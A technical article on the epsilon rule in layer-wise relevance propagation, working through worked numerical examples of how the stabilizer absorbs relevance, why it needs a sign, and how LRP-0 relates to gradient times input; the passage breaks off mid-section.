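# The epsilon rule in layer-wise relevance propagation and its stabilizer term

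## What layer-wise relevance propagation does and where small denominators arise

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. For example, it can divide the score that a network gave to the class "rooster" for one photograph among the pixels, giving each pixel a positive or negative share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) lists later uses on text, video, brain scans and recordings of human gait. The epsilon rule is one of LRP's formulas for dividing a score. It adds a small number, called the stabilizer or epsilon, to the absolute value of a denominator that can otherwise come very close to zero.

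People want such explanations because the networks are too large to understand by reading their weights. VGG-16, an image classifier often used in this literature, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. A network can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning model that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the pictures. A map of which pixels contributed to the score exposes that kind of shortcut.

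### Networks and notation

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation, and computes it from the activations in the layer below. Take two neighboring layers, and let $i$ stand for a neuron in the lower one and $j$ for a neuron in the upper one. Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$. The connection from $i$ to $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$, and neuron $j$ has a bias $b_j$, a constant that does not depend on the input. Training fixes the weights and biases, and LRP leaves them alone. One step of the forward pass is then

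$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j).$$

The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. The sum $z_j$, which includes the bias, is the pre-activation of neuron $j$. The activation function $g$ is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(z) = \max(0, z)$. In the lowest layer, the activations are the inputs, such as pixel values, written $x_i$ where the distinction matters.

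In a dense layer, every neuron connects to every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron connects only to a small patch of the layer below. Neurons at different positions share weights, so the layer detects the same pattern everywhere in the image. A typical image classifier has a stack of convolutional layers followed by a few dense ones. The last layer has one neuron per class, and its value is the class's logit, the raw score before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities.

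### The backward pass

LRP runs after the forward pass and reuses its activations. The user first picks one output neuron, whose logit is $f$. LRP sets that neuron's relevance to $f$ and every other output neuron's relevance to zero (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). The user usually picks the neuron for the class that the network predicted. When the prediction is wrong, it can be more useful to start from the correct class and see what evidence the network found for it.

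From there the procedure works down one layer at a time. Suppose neuron $j$ already has relevance $R_j$. It sends each of its inputs a message, $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, which is the part of $R_j$ that goes to neuron $i$. The most basic rule makes the message proportional to the contribution, and a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages that reach it:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

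This rule is LRP-0, also called LRP-z (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*) and the "z-rule" (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026). Samek and colleagues explain intuitively why it multiplies activation by weight. A strongly active neuron encodes a feature that is present in the input, but that feature may not affect the decision. The weight measures how strongly the feature affects the next neuron.

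A neuron with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let the first input have activation 2 and weight 1.5, so that it contributes 3, and let the second have activation 1 and weight −1, so that it contributes −1. With no bias the pre-activation is 2. If the layers above have given this neuron a relevance of 4, the messages are

$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot 4 = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-1}{2} \cdot 4 = -2.$$

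The first input receives more relevance than the neuron had, and the second receives a negative amount because its contribution has the opposite sign. If either input also feeds other neurons in the upper layer, its relevance is the sum of the messages from all the neurons it feeds.

The two messages sum to 4, the relevance the neuron started with. This property is called conservation. Total relevance is the same in every layer, so the shares at the input add up to the logit. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives a one-line proof for a layer without biases. Summing the messages over $i$ makes the numerator $\sum_i z_{ij}$, which equals $z_j$, so the fraction is 1 as long as $z_j$ is not zero.

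With a bias, conservation at the inputs is only approximate. Bach and colleagues give the total that a neuron passes down as

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

Adding a bias of 2 to the neuron above raises its pre-activation to 4 and changes the messages to 3 and −1, so half of its relevance of 4 never reaches an input. With a bias of −1 instead, the pre-activation falls to 1, the messages grow to 12 and −4, and the inputs together get 8, twice the neuron's relevance. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) accounts for this by treating the bias as the weight of an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. That neuron gets a share of the relevance like any other input, and the share stays there because nothing lies below it.

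Conservation is a weak requirement on its own. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the two-input neuron without a bias, this rule would assign relevances of 3 and 1 to the inputs. The total is correct, but the second input appears to support an output that it lowered. LRP-0 keeps the signs, so the final map can be read as evidence for and against the network's output.

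The map is usually a heatmap, with red marking inputs with positive relevance and blue marking those with negative relevance. Practitioners commonly divide all scores by the largest absolute score before coloring. The heatmap then shows the relative sizes of the scores but not their total, so readers can't tell from it whether conservation failed.

### When the denominator is close to zero

LRP-0 divides by the pre-activation $z_j$, which can be small even when the contributions behind it are large, because they can cancel. Bach and colleagues identified this as the drawback of the rule, since for small $z_j$ the messages "can take unbounded values". The table shows the same neuron, without a bias and with its relevance held at 4, as the second input's contribution cancels more and more of the first's.

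| Second contribution | Pre-activation | Message to first input | Message to second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 | 12 | −8 | 4 |
| −2.9 | 0.1 | 120 | −116 | 4 |
| −2.99 | 0.01 | 1,200 | −1,196 | 4 |

The first input contributes 3 in every row, yet its message grows two hundredfold. Conservation holds throughout and gives no warning.

The messages in the table grow so large because the relevance is held at 4, and in many networks it would not stay at 4. Under LRP-0, the relevance of a hidden neuron is its activation times a factor $c_j$ that comes from the layers above. An active ReLU neuron's activation equals its pre-activation, so the small number appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Ancona and colleagues express this with the ratio $g(z)/z$, which stays bounded near zero for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent even without a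 stabilizer. If $c_j$ is 2 in every row of the table, the relevance falls from 4 in the first row to 0.02 in the last, where the messages are 6 and −5.98.

Those numbers are no longer enormous, but they are still odd, because a neuron that adds almost nothing to the output passes down two large scores of opposite sign, as large as those of a neuron that matters. Many such neurons in a layer can fill a heatmap with strong red and blue values that mostly cancel.

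The ratio of a unit's activation to its pre-activation can become large with activation functions other than ReLU. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at a pre-activation of 0.01 the ratio is already about 50, and it grows further as the pre-activation approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful maps on handwritten digits with the sigmoid and with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is also positive at zero. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspect that this ratio is the cause.

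The denominator must also include the bias. Nyiri and Gibaru leave it out of LRP-0, so a ReLU neuron's activation can be much larger than its denominator. With contributions of 3 and −2.99 and a bias of 1, for example, the activation is 1.01 but the denominator is 0.01, so their ratio is 101 instead of 1. Nyiri and Gibaru blame small denominators for LRP-0's poor maps in two experiments. The first used a network of three dense layers, with 256, 128 and 10 neurons, trained on digits over uneven gray backgrounds. The network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest explained little. The second used VGG-16 on ordinary photographs, with results they call "quite disappointing". Neither experiment separates the effect of small denominators from that of gradient noise, which spoils LRP-0 maps of VGG-16 even when no division causes a problem.

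Bach and colleagues proposed two remedies for small denominators. The epsilon rule pushes the denominator away from zero but loses some relevance. The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately so that they cannot cancel in a denominator.

### Noisy gradients and the other rules

The gradient enters through a simpler method of explanation. Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the explained output with respect to that input:

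$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method involves no division. In ReLU networks it gives the same scores as LRP-0, so any problem with the gradient also affects LRP-0.

The gradient can be unreliable in deep networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighboring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next. They call this gradient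 shattering. For plain ReLU networks, they proved under simplifying assumptions that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, which leaves about a thousandth after ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged. With suitable rescaling, it falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth.

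That analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, so the halving law does not predict how noisy a trained classifier's map will be. Trained networks can still produce noisy maps, though. Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied LRP-0 to every layer of a trained VGG-16, using a picture of a dog and a cat, and got intricate, speckled maps that looked much the same whichever animal they explained. They attribute the speckle to gradient shattering.

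Besides LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, three other rules come up often:

- The alpha-beta rule shares relevance among the positive contributions and among the negative ones separately, then combines the two results with weights α and β.
- The gamma rule enlarges every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before sharing, which favors inputs that raise the pre-activation.
- The flat rule gives all inputs of a neuron equal shares, whatever their activations and weights.

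The sign convention for β in the alpha-beta rule differs between papers. Bach and colleagues add the two parts and require α + β = 1, while Samek and colleagues subtract the second part and require α − β = 1, so β = −1 in the first convention is equivalent to β = 1 in the second.

Early work with LRP applied a single rule to the whole network. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, call the resulting explanations subpar. The usual practice now is a composite strategy, which applies different rules to different layers according to their type or position.

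## Applying the epsilon rule to one layer and counting the absorbed relevance

The epsilon rule makes one change to LRP-0. Before dividing by the pre-activation $z_j$, it moves that number away from zero by a fixed amount $\varepsilon \ge 0$, upward if $z_j$ is positive and downward if it is negative. Bach and colleagues define the message from neuron $j$ to its input $i$ in two cases:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j & \text{if } z_j \ge 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j - \varepsilon}\, R_j & \text{if } z_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

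An input's relevance is still the sum of the messages that reach it, and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives LRP-0. Later papers usually merge the two cases into one denominator, $z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)$. Koenen and Wright (2023) write it this way in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, as do Anders and colleagues.

All the messages from one neuron share a denominator, so the stabilizer shrinks them by the same factor. An input that contributed three times as much as another still gets three times as much relevance from that neuron. The rule can still change how much relevance one neuron passes down compared with the others in its layer.

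### The computation in four steps

A dense layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others has almost 17 million messages, and programs don't compute them one at a time. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, gets the same totals from four operations on whole layers. With the signed stabilizer they are:

1. Stabilized forward sum: compute every $z_j$ again, bias included, and add $\varepsilon$ to it or subtract $\varepsilon$ from it according to its sign. Call the result $\tilde z_j$.
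2. Division: $s_j = R_j / \tilde z_j$.
3. Transposed pass: $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} s_j$, which uses the layer's own weight matrix in the opposite direction.
4. Product with the activations: $R_i = a_i c_i$.

The activation $a_i$ is a factor in every message that neuron $i$ receives, so we can multiply by it once, in the last step. For a dense layer, each step takes one line of code.

Take two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and two neurons above them, with no biases and no ReLU. The first neuron has weights 1.5 and −1, so its pre-activation is 2, and it has relevance 4. The second has weights −1 and 1.5, a pre-activation of −0.5 and relevance −1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the stabilized sums are 2.5 and −1, and division gives $s = (1.6,\ 1)$. The transposed pass then gives

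$$c_1 = 1.5 \cdot 1.6 - 1 \cdot 1 = 1.4, \qquad c_2 = -1 \cdot 1.6 + 1.5 \cdot 1 = -0.1,$$

and multiplying by the activations gives the inputs relevances of 2.8 and −0.1.

LRP-0 would have given the two inputs scores of 2 and 1. The stabilizer shrank all four messages, yet the first input's score rose and the second's changed sign. The first input gets a positive message from one neuron and a negative message from the other. The stabilizer shrank the positive message by a fifth, from 6 to 4.8, and the negative one by half, from −4 to −2, so their sum rose. Each neuron can absorb a different fraction of its relevance, so an input's final score can move in either direction.

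In a convolutional layer, writing out the transposed weight matrix would be wasteful, so Montavon computes step 3 by automatic differentiation. The program forms the sum $\sum_j \tilde z_j s_j$, treats every $s_j$ as a constant, and differentiates with respect to the activations. The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $\sum_j w_{ij} s_j$, which is $c_i$. This also works for any other linear layer, including average pooling. If the program computes $\varepsilon$ from the pre-activations, it has to treat that value as a constant too, or the derivative picks up extra terms. Batch normalization layers, which rescale and shift activations, have to be handled beforehand. According to Samek and colleagues, they are usually fused with the dense or convolutional layers they connect to, and the four steps then use the fused layer's weights and bias.

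### Why the stabilizer needs a sign

Montavon's code leaves the sign out of the stabilizer, so it adds a positive amount to every pre-activation. For positive pre-activations, the result is the same as with the sign. For negative ones, the added amount pushes the denominator toward zero, which the stabilizer is supposed to prevent. The table shows how much relevance a neuron without a bias passes down in each case when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

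| Pre-activation | Denominator, signed | Relevance passed down | Denominator, unsigned | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | 38% | 0.2 | −150% |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| −0.6 | −1.1 | 55% | −0.1 | 600% |
| −5 | −5.5 | 91% | −4.5 | 111% |

The unsigned version divides by zero at a pre-activation of −0.5. Near that value, it either multiplies the relevance several times or reverses its sign. Even at −5, it adds relevance when it should remove some.

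Montavon's tutorial still produces sensible maps because its networks use ReLU. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation has an activation of zero, and step 4 multiplies by that activation, so the neuron's relevance is already zero before it is propagated to the layer below. Dividing that zero by any nonzero denominator still gives zero. The only exception is a denominator of exactly zero, which requires the pre-activation to equal $-\varepsilon$ to the last digit.

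The mistake affects the result when a neuron with a negative pre-activation has nonzero relevance. This happens with hyperbolic tangent neurons and with an output neuron whose logit is negative. Montavon avoids the second case by adding a ReLU to the output layer, which changes nothing as long as the explained score is positive. The problem can also occur in a ReLU network under the flat rule, because that rule gives relevance even to inactive neurons. Copying the unsigned line from a ReLU network into another kind of network may produce a wrong map without an error message.

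The sign of zero needs its own definition in the epsilon rule, because mathematics and the common numerical libraries set it to zero. With that convention, the denominator $z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)$ is zero when $z_j$ is zero, so the stabilizer fails in the one case where it is indispensable. A pre-activation of exactly zero is common, unlike one of exactly $-\varepsilon$. It occurs, for example, when every ReLU neuron in a small patch of an image is inactive and the layer above has no bias. The neuron above the patch then also has zero relevance, and computers evaluate zero divided by zero as "not a number". The transposed pass spreads that value to every input of the neuron.

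The definition by Bach and colleagues groups zero with the positive values, so the rule adds $\varepsilon$ when $z_j = 0$. Two Python libraries do the same. Zennit, the LRP library that Anders and colleagues built on PyTorch, multiplies $\varepsilon$ by each entry's sign and counts the sign of zero as +1. tdhook multiplies $\varepsilon$ by −1 raised to the power of the test $z_j < 0$, which counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the factor at zero is also +1.

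Defining the sign of zero as −1 instead of +1 would also prevent division by zero. The choice matters only if a neuron has a pre-activation of zero and nonzero relevance. Under LRP-0 and the epsilon rule, this can't happen with ReLU or the hyperbolic tangent, but it can with the sigmoid. If such a neuron has contributions of 3 and −3 and relevance 1, then with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ its messages are 6 and −6 if the sign of zero is +1, and −6 and 6 if it is −1. A tiny change in the input that pushes the pre-activation across zero also flips the signs of the messages, and the stabilizer limits the size of this jump but doesn't remove it.

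Montavon's code also uses the stabilizer for two purposes in a single line. In every layer it adds a billionth, a numerical epsilon that is far below typical pre-activations and only prevents division by zero. In one layer of the digit network it also adds a tenth of the root mean square of the pre-activations, a filtering epsilon large enough to change the explanation. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* gives the two purposes separate argument names, "stabilizer" for the safe division that many rules need and "epsilon" for the epsilon rule itself.

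### The kept share

How much relevance a neuron loses follows from adding up its messages. The contributions $z_{ij}$ sum to the pre-activation minus the bias, $z_j - b_j$. For a non-negative pre-activation, the share of $R_j$ that reaches the layer below is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j}}{R_j} = \frac{z_j - b_j}{z_j + \varepsilon} = 1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}.$$

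This expression gives the share of the relevance that is kept. Bach and colleagues write the last two terms as one fraction, but separating them shows where the rest of the relevance goes. The bias absorbs the term with $b_j$ in the numerator, and the stabilizer absorbs the term with $\varepsilon$ in the numerator. For a negative pre-activation, $-\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ throughout.

Without a bias, a neuron keeps a share $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance, whether its pre-activation $z_j$ is positive or negative. It keeps 91% when $|z_j|$ is ten times $\varepsilon$, half when the two are equal, and 9% when $|z_j|$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$. Every neuron loses some relevance, and the lost share grows smoothly, with no threshold, as $|z_j|$ shrinks. Zennit also offers a version with a threshold, which raises the absolute value of the denominator to $\varepsilon$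 only if it is smaller than that. In this version, a neuron with $|z_j|$ at or above $\varepsilon$ loses nothing, and one below it keeps $|z_j| / \varepsilon$ of its relevance.

Biases can matter far more than the stabilizer. Take a neuron with a pre-activation of 2, of which 1.5 comes from the bias and 0.5 from the inputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. The denominator is 2.1, and the relevance divides as follows:

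$$\frac{0.5}{2.1} \approx 24\% \text{ kept}, \qquad \frac{1.5}{2.1} \approx 71\% \text{ to the bias}, \qquad \frac{0.1}{2.1} \approx 5\% \text{ to the stabilizer}.$$

About three quarters of the relevance is missing from the sum of the messages, but the stabilizer accounts for only a small part of this loss. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ raises the kept share only to 25%.

A negative bias injects relevance, as it does under LRP-0. If the inputs contribute 3.5 and the bias is −1.5, the pre-activation is again 2, but the inputs now receive $3.5 / 2.1$, or 167% of the neuron's relevance. The bias accounts for −71% and the stabilizer for 5%. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 1.5 would bring the inputs' share to exactly 100%, because the stabilizer would then absorb as much relevance as the bias injects. A relevance total that matches the network's output is therefore weak evidence that no relevance was lost,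 because equal gains and losses cancel.

Bach and colleagues mention redistributing the bias's share of the relevance to the inputs, so that only the stabilizer absorbs relevance. Koenen and Wright do not redistribute the bias's share under LRP-0, the epsilon rule or the alpha-beta rule.

The kept share also has a geometric reading, which comes from deep Taylor decomposition. This theory treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it and explains the difference between its value at the actual activations and its value at some reference point. In the account by Samek and colleagues, LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point at the origin, where all the activations are zero. The epsilon rule corresponds to a reference point at a fraction $\delta$ of the actual activations, with

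$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{a_j + \varepsilon}.$$

For an active ReLU neuron, $a_j$ equals $z_j$, so $\delta$ is the share of relevance that the stabilizer absorbs. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a neuron with an activation of 10 has its reference point at about 5% of the actual activations, close to the origin. For a neuron with an activation of 0.5, the reference point is halfway to the actual activations. If there is no bias, half of that neuron's relevance is already present at the reference point, which leaves the other half to explain. Samek and colleagues consider a reference point nearer to the data an advantage because it brings fewer irrelevant factors into the explanation. This reinterpretation of the rule gives the same numbers as the formula above.

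### "Weak or contradictory"

Samek and colleagues write that the stabilizer absorbs relevance when the contributions to a neuron are "weak or contradictory", and Anders and colleagues use the same pair of adjectives. The kept share allows a check of that description. Consider three neurons without biases, each with relevance 1:

- Neuron A has contributions of 6 and 4, which sum to 10.
- Neuron B has contributions of 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5.
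- Neuron C has contributions of 5.5 and −5.0, which also sum to 0.5.

B receives weak contributions and C receives contradictory ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, A keeps 95% of its relevance, while B and C keep 50% each. These percentages fit the description, but the messages look different.

| Neuron | Messages at ε = 0 | Messages at ε = 0.5 | Messages at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.57 and 0.38 | 0.40 and 0.27 |
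| B | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.05 and 0.04 |
| C | 11 and −10 | 5.5 and −5.0 | 1.0 and −0.91 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the rule absorbs half of C's relevance, but C's inputs still receive 5.5 and −5.0, far larger in magnitude than what A's inputs receive. The denominator depends on a neuron's contributions only through their net sum, which is the same for B and C, so the rule shrinks both neurons' messages by the same factor. C's messages therefore remain at least about 18 times as large in magnitude as B's.

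C's largest message falls to 1, C's original relevance, only when $\varepsilon$ reaches 5. At that value, A has lost a third of its relevance and B has lost 91%, so no single value of $\varepsilon$ can reduce C's messages this much without removing most of B's relevance.

Contradiction alone doesn't cause absorption either. A neuron with contributions of 15 and −5 has a pre-activation of 10, so it keeps 95% of its relevance, just as A does. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Samek and colleagues say more exactly that the rule drives to zero the relevance of neurons with "weak net contributions".

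There is still an argument for using the net sum as a stand-in for contradiction. Bach and colleagues reason that a small pre-activation can sometimes result from positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. This seems likely to be the usual cause in a layer with thousands of inputs, since a neuron like B would need nearly all of its contributions to be tiny or zero. If most neurons with small pre-activations are like C, absorbing their relevance reduces the contradictory part of the explanation. However, the reduction is proportional and doesn't limit how large the remaining messages can be relative to the neuron's relevance.

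The rule does limit the ratio of message to relevance, which cannot exceed $|z_{ij}| / \varepsilon$. For C, this limit is 11 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 5.5 million at a numerical epsilon of one millionth. Koenen and Wright warn that even with the stabilizer, large contributions that cancel in the pre-activation can magnify the relevance in the layer below, and that in very deep networks the values may build up until they strain the range of floating-point numbers.

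Holding the relevance at 1, as in the earlier table of cancelling contributions, makes C look worse than it would in most ReLU networks. If each neuron's relevance equals its activation instead, A starts with relevance 10, and B and C start with 0.5 each. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, A then sends 5.7 and 3.8, B sends 0.15 and 0.10, and C sends 2.75 and −2.5. C's messages are half of what LRP-0 would send and smaller than A's, but they are still more than 18 times the size of B's, even though C adds no more to the output than B does.

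### The leak in the digit maps

Bach and colleagues, who proposed the stabilizer, left it out of one of their main experiments. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the longest-trained network classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. They used LRP-0 for the pixel maps of these networks because, they wrote, stabilizers make relevance "leak from one layer to another", in particular when they explained a digit for a class other than its own.

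They report this observation without quantifying it. The accompanying figure shows 16 randomly chosen digits, each explained for all ten classes, but those maps come from LRP-0, so they can't show the leak. The arithmetic of the rule supports the observation in two places.

If $\varepsilon$ also applies in the output layer, an output neuron with a small logit passes on only a small share of its relevance, and a class that the network rejects often has a small logit. In Montavon's digit network, one image of a 2 got a score of 49.1 for the class "2" and 1.4 for the class "7". With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and no bias, the explanation for "2" would keep 99% of its relevance at this first step and the explanation for "7" would keep 74%. This loss is fairly harmless for a heatmap because it scales every pixel by the same factor, which cancels when the scores are divided by the largest one.

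Absorption can distort the explanation more in the hidden layers. Suppose two hidden neurons have activations of 10 and 2 and no biases. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they pass down 95% and 80% of their relevance, whichever class the user explains. For the correct class, let their relevances be 10 and −1, which add up to a logit of 9. After absorption, they pass down a total of 8.7, a loss of 3%. For a wrong class with strong evidence both for and against it, let the relevances be 10 and −9, which add up to a logit of only 1. The total passed down is 2.3. If the neuron with the smaller activation has the positive relevance instead, the total is −0.6, so the map has a negative total for a class to which the network gave a positive score.

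The neurons are the same in these cases. The total relevance for a wrong class is a small difference between large positive and negative amounts, so a stabilizer that absorbs more from one side than the other easily distorts it. Rescaling the heatmap doesn't remove this error, because the error changes the balance between positive and negative pixels.

Bach and colleagues wanted to study that balance. In one example, they explained a handwritten 4 for the class "9", and the open top of the digit counted as negative evidence because a 9 would have a stroke closing the loop. In another test, they explained images of a 3 for the class "8" and inverted the pixels with the most negative scores first. After enough inversions, the network classified the images as an 8. A method that removes positive and negative relevance at different rates is poorly suited to such experiments. This matters less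 when the user explains only the predicted class, and Bach and colleagues did use stabilizers for their heatmaps of photographs.

Samek and colleagues say that the epsilon rule dissipates this relevance "by design" to improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The two views are compatible, because absorbing the relevance of neurons with small pre-activations can both remove noise from a map and stop its values from summing to the total they are supposed to divide up.

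### What the alpha-beta rule offers instead

Bach and colleagues offered the alpha-beta rule as a way to stabilize the division without this leak. With a superscript plus for positive parts and a superscript minus for negative parts, it reads

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, plus the bias if it is positive, and $z_j^-$ is the corresponding sum of negative terms. Bach and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ for their photographs. With these values, neuron C sends messages of 2 and −1, compared with 11 and −10 under LRP-0. The new messages add up to 1, so C loses no relevance.

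The rule doesn't always conserve relevance. A bias still takes a share of whichever sum it belongs to. And if a neuron has contributions of only one sign, one of the fractions becomes zero divided by zero. Neuron A has no negative contributions, so a program that sets the undefined fraction to zero would send 1.2 and 0.8 to its inputs, for a total of twice A's relevance. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ prevents the doubling but also discards all the negative evidence. Neurons with contributions of only one sign should be rare in wide layers with weights of both signs.

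The larger drawback is that the user fixes the balance between positive and negative evidence in advance. Bach and colleagues note that the ratio of negative to positive messages is $-\beta / (1 - \beta)$ for each neuron, which is 1 to 2 when $\beta = -1$. The neuron with contributions of 15 and −5 sends a total of 2 and −1, as C does, although its positive side is three times as strong as its negative side, while C's two sides are almost equal. The epsilon rule would preserve that difference at any value of $\varepsilon$. Bach and colleagues consider the fixed ratio reasonable for ReLU neurons, which are active only when the positive side outweighs the negative, but they also say it explains why their alpha-beta heatmaps are mostly positive.

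The alpha-beta rule also does not filter relevance. It passes on all of C's relevance, and all of B's too if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, however small their pre-activations are. A user who wants weak neurons to count for less needs a stabilizer and has to accept that it absorbs some of the relevance.

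## How explanations change as epsilon grows

The stabilizer scales all the messages from one neuron by the same factor, and these factors combine across the network. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. The epsilon rule differs from gradient times input only in how it treats the ReLUs.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence by applying LRP-0 to two successive layers and showing that the activations between them cancel. An induction over the layers gives the same result for any depth. The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the explained logit $f$ with respect to that activation:

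$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

The induction starts at the top hidden layer. The output neuron's relevance and pre-activation are both $f$, so its message to neuron $j$ is $\frac{a_j w_j}{f} \cdot f = a_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the weight from $j$ to the output. This weight is also the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$, so the claim holds in this layer.

Now suppose the claim holds in some layer with neurons $j$. Putting it into LRP-0 gives, for a neuron $i$ in the layer below,

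$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

The ratio $a_j / z_j$ is 1 for an active ReLU neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the same as the derivative of the ReLU. The sum on the right is therefore what the chain rule gives for $\partial f / \partial a_i$, so the claim also holds in the lower layer. At the inputs it becomes $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. When a pre-activation is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined and can be set to 0.

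The proof requires the bias in the denominator, since otherwise the ratio for an active neuron is not 1. The backward pass must also start from a logit, so for a network that ends in a sigmoid or softmax, Shrikumar and colleagues explain the linear value before that function. The proof still holds with max pooling, because LRP and the gradient both send everything to the largest input. Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise-linear activation functions in general, which is slightly too broad, because a function that levels off at 1 has a derivative of zero there but a positive ratio of activation to pre-activation.

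A small network shows the equivalence in numbers. It has two inputs, both equal to 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - 2.9x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 5h_2.$$

The neuron $h_1$ is strongly active, with an activation of 3. The neuron $h_2$ is weakly active, with an activation of 0.1, because its two contributions almost cancel. The output is 3.5, of which $h_1$ receives 3 as its relevance and $h_2$ receives 0.5. LRP-0 then gives the inputs

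$$R_1 = \frac{2}{3} \cdot 3 + \frac{3}{0.1} \cdot 0.5 = 17, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{3} \cdot 3 - \frac{2.9}{0.1} \cdot 0.5 = -13.5.$$

The derivatives of the output are $2 + 5 \cdot 3 = 17$ and $1 - 5 \cdot 2.9 = -13.5$. Both inputs are 1, so multiplying the derivatives by the inputs gives the same values.

Dividing by 0.1 does no harm here. The relevance of $h_2$ divided by its pre-activation is $0.5 / 0.1 = 5$, which is its output weight, and the ratio would still be 5 if the pre-activation were 0.001. In any ReLU network, this ratio is a derivative, so it can be large because the weights above are large, but not because the denominator is small. Shrikumar and colleagues note that gradient times input is the exact limit of the epsilon rule as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and that computing it directly avoids the numerical problem.

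So the speckle in an LRP-0 map of a ReLU network is gradient noise, and remedies for noisy gradients should work on it. In *SmoothLRP*, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021) tried one such remedy, averaging LRP maps over 50 copies of an image, each with a little random noise added. On a photograph of a castle, explained for VGG-16, the averaged maps had visibly less noise in the area below the castle. The pixels also formed more connected regions, most clearly with LRP-0. The result fits the equivalence, but the evidence is mostly visual, and Raulf and colleagues call the improvements minor.

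### The epsilon rule as a softer ReLU gradient

Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, repeat this argument with a nonzero epsilon. They divide each neuron's relevance by its activation, which gives the factor $c_j = R_j / a_j$, and rewrite the epsilon rule in terms of it:

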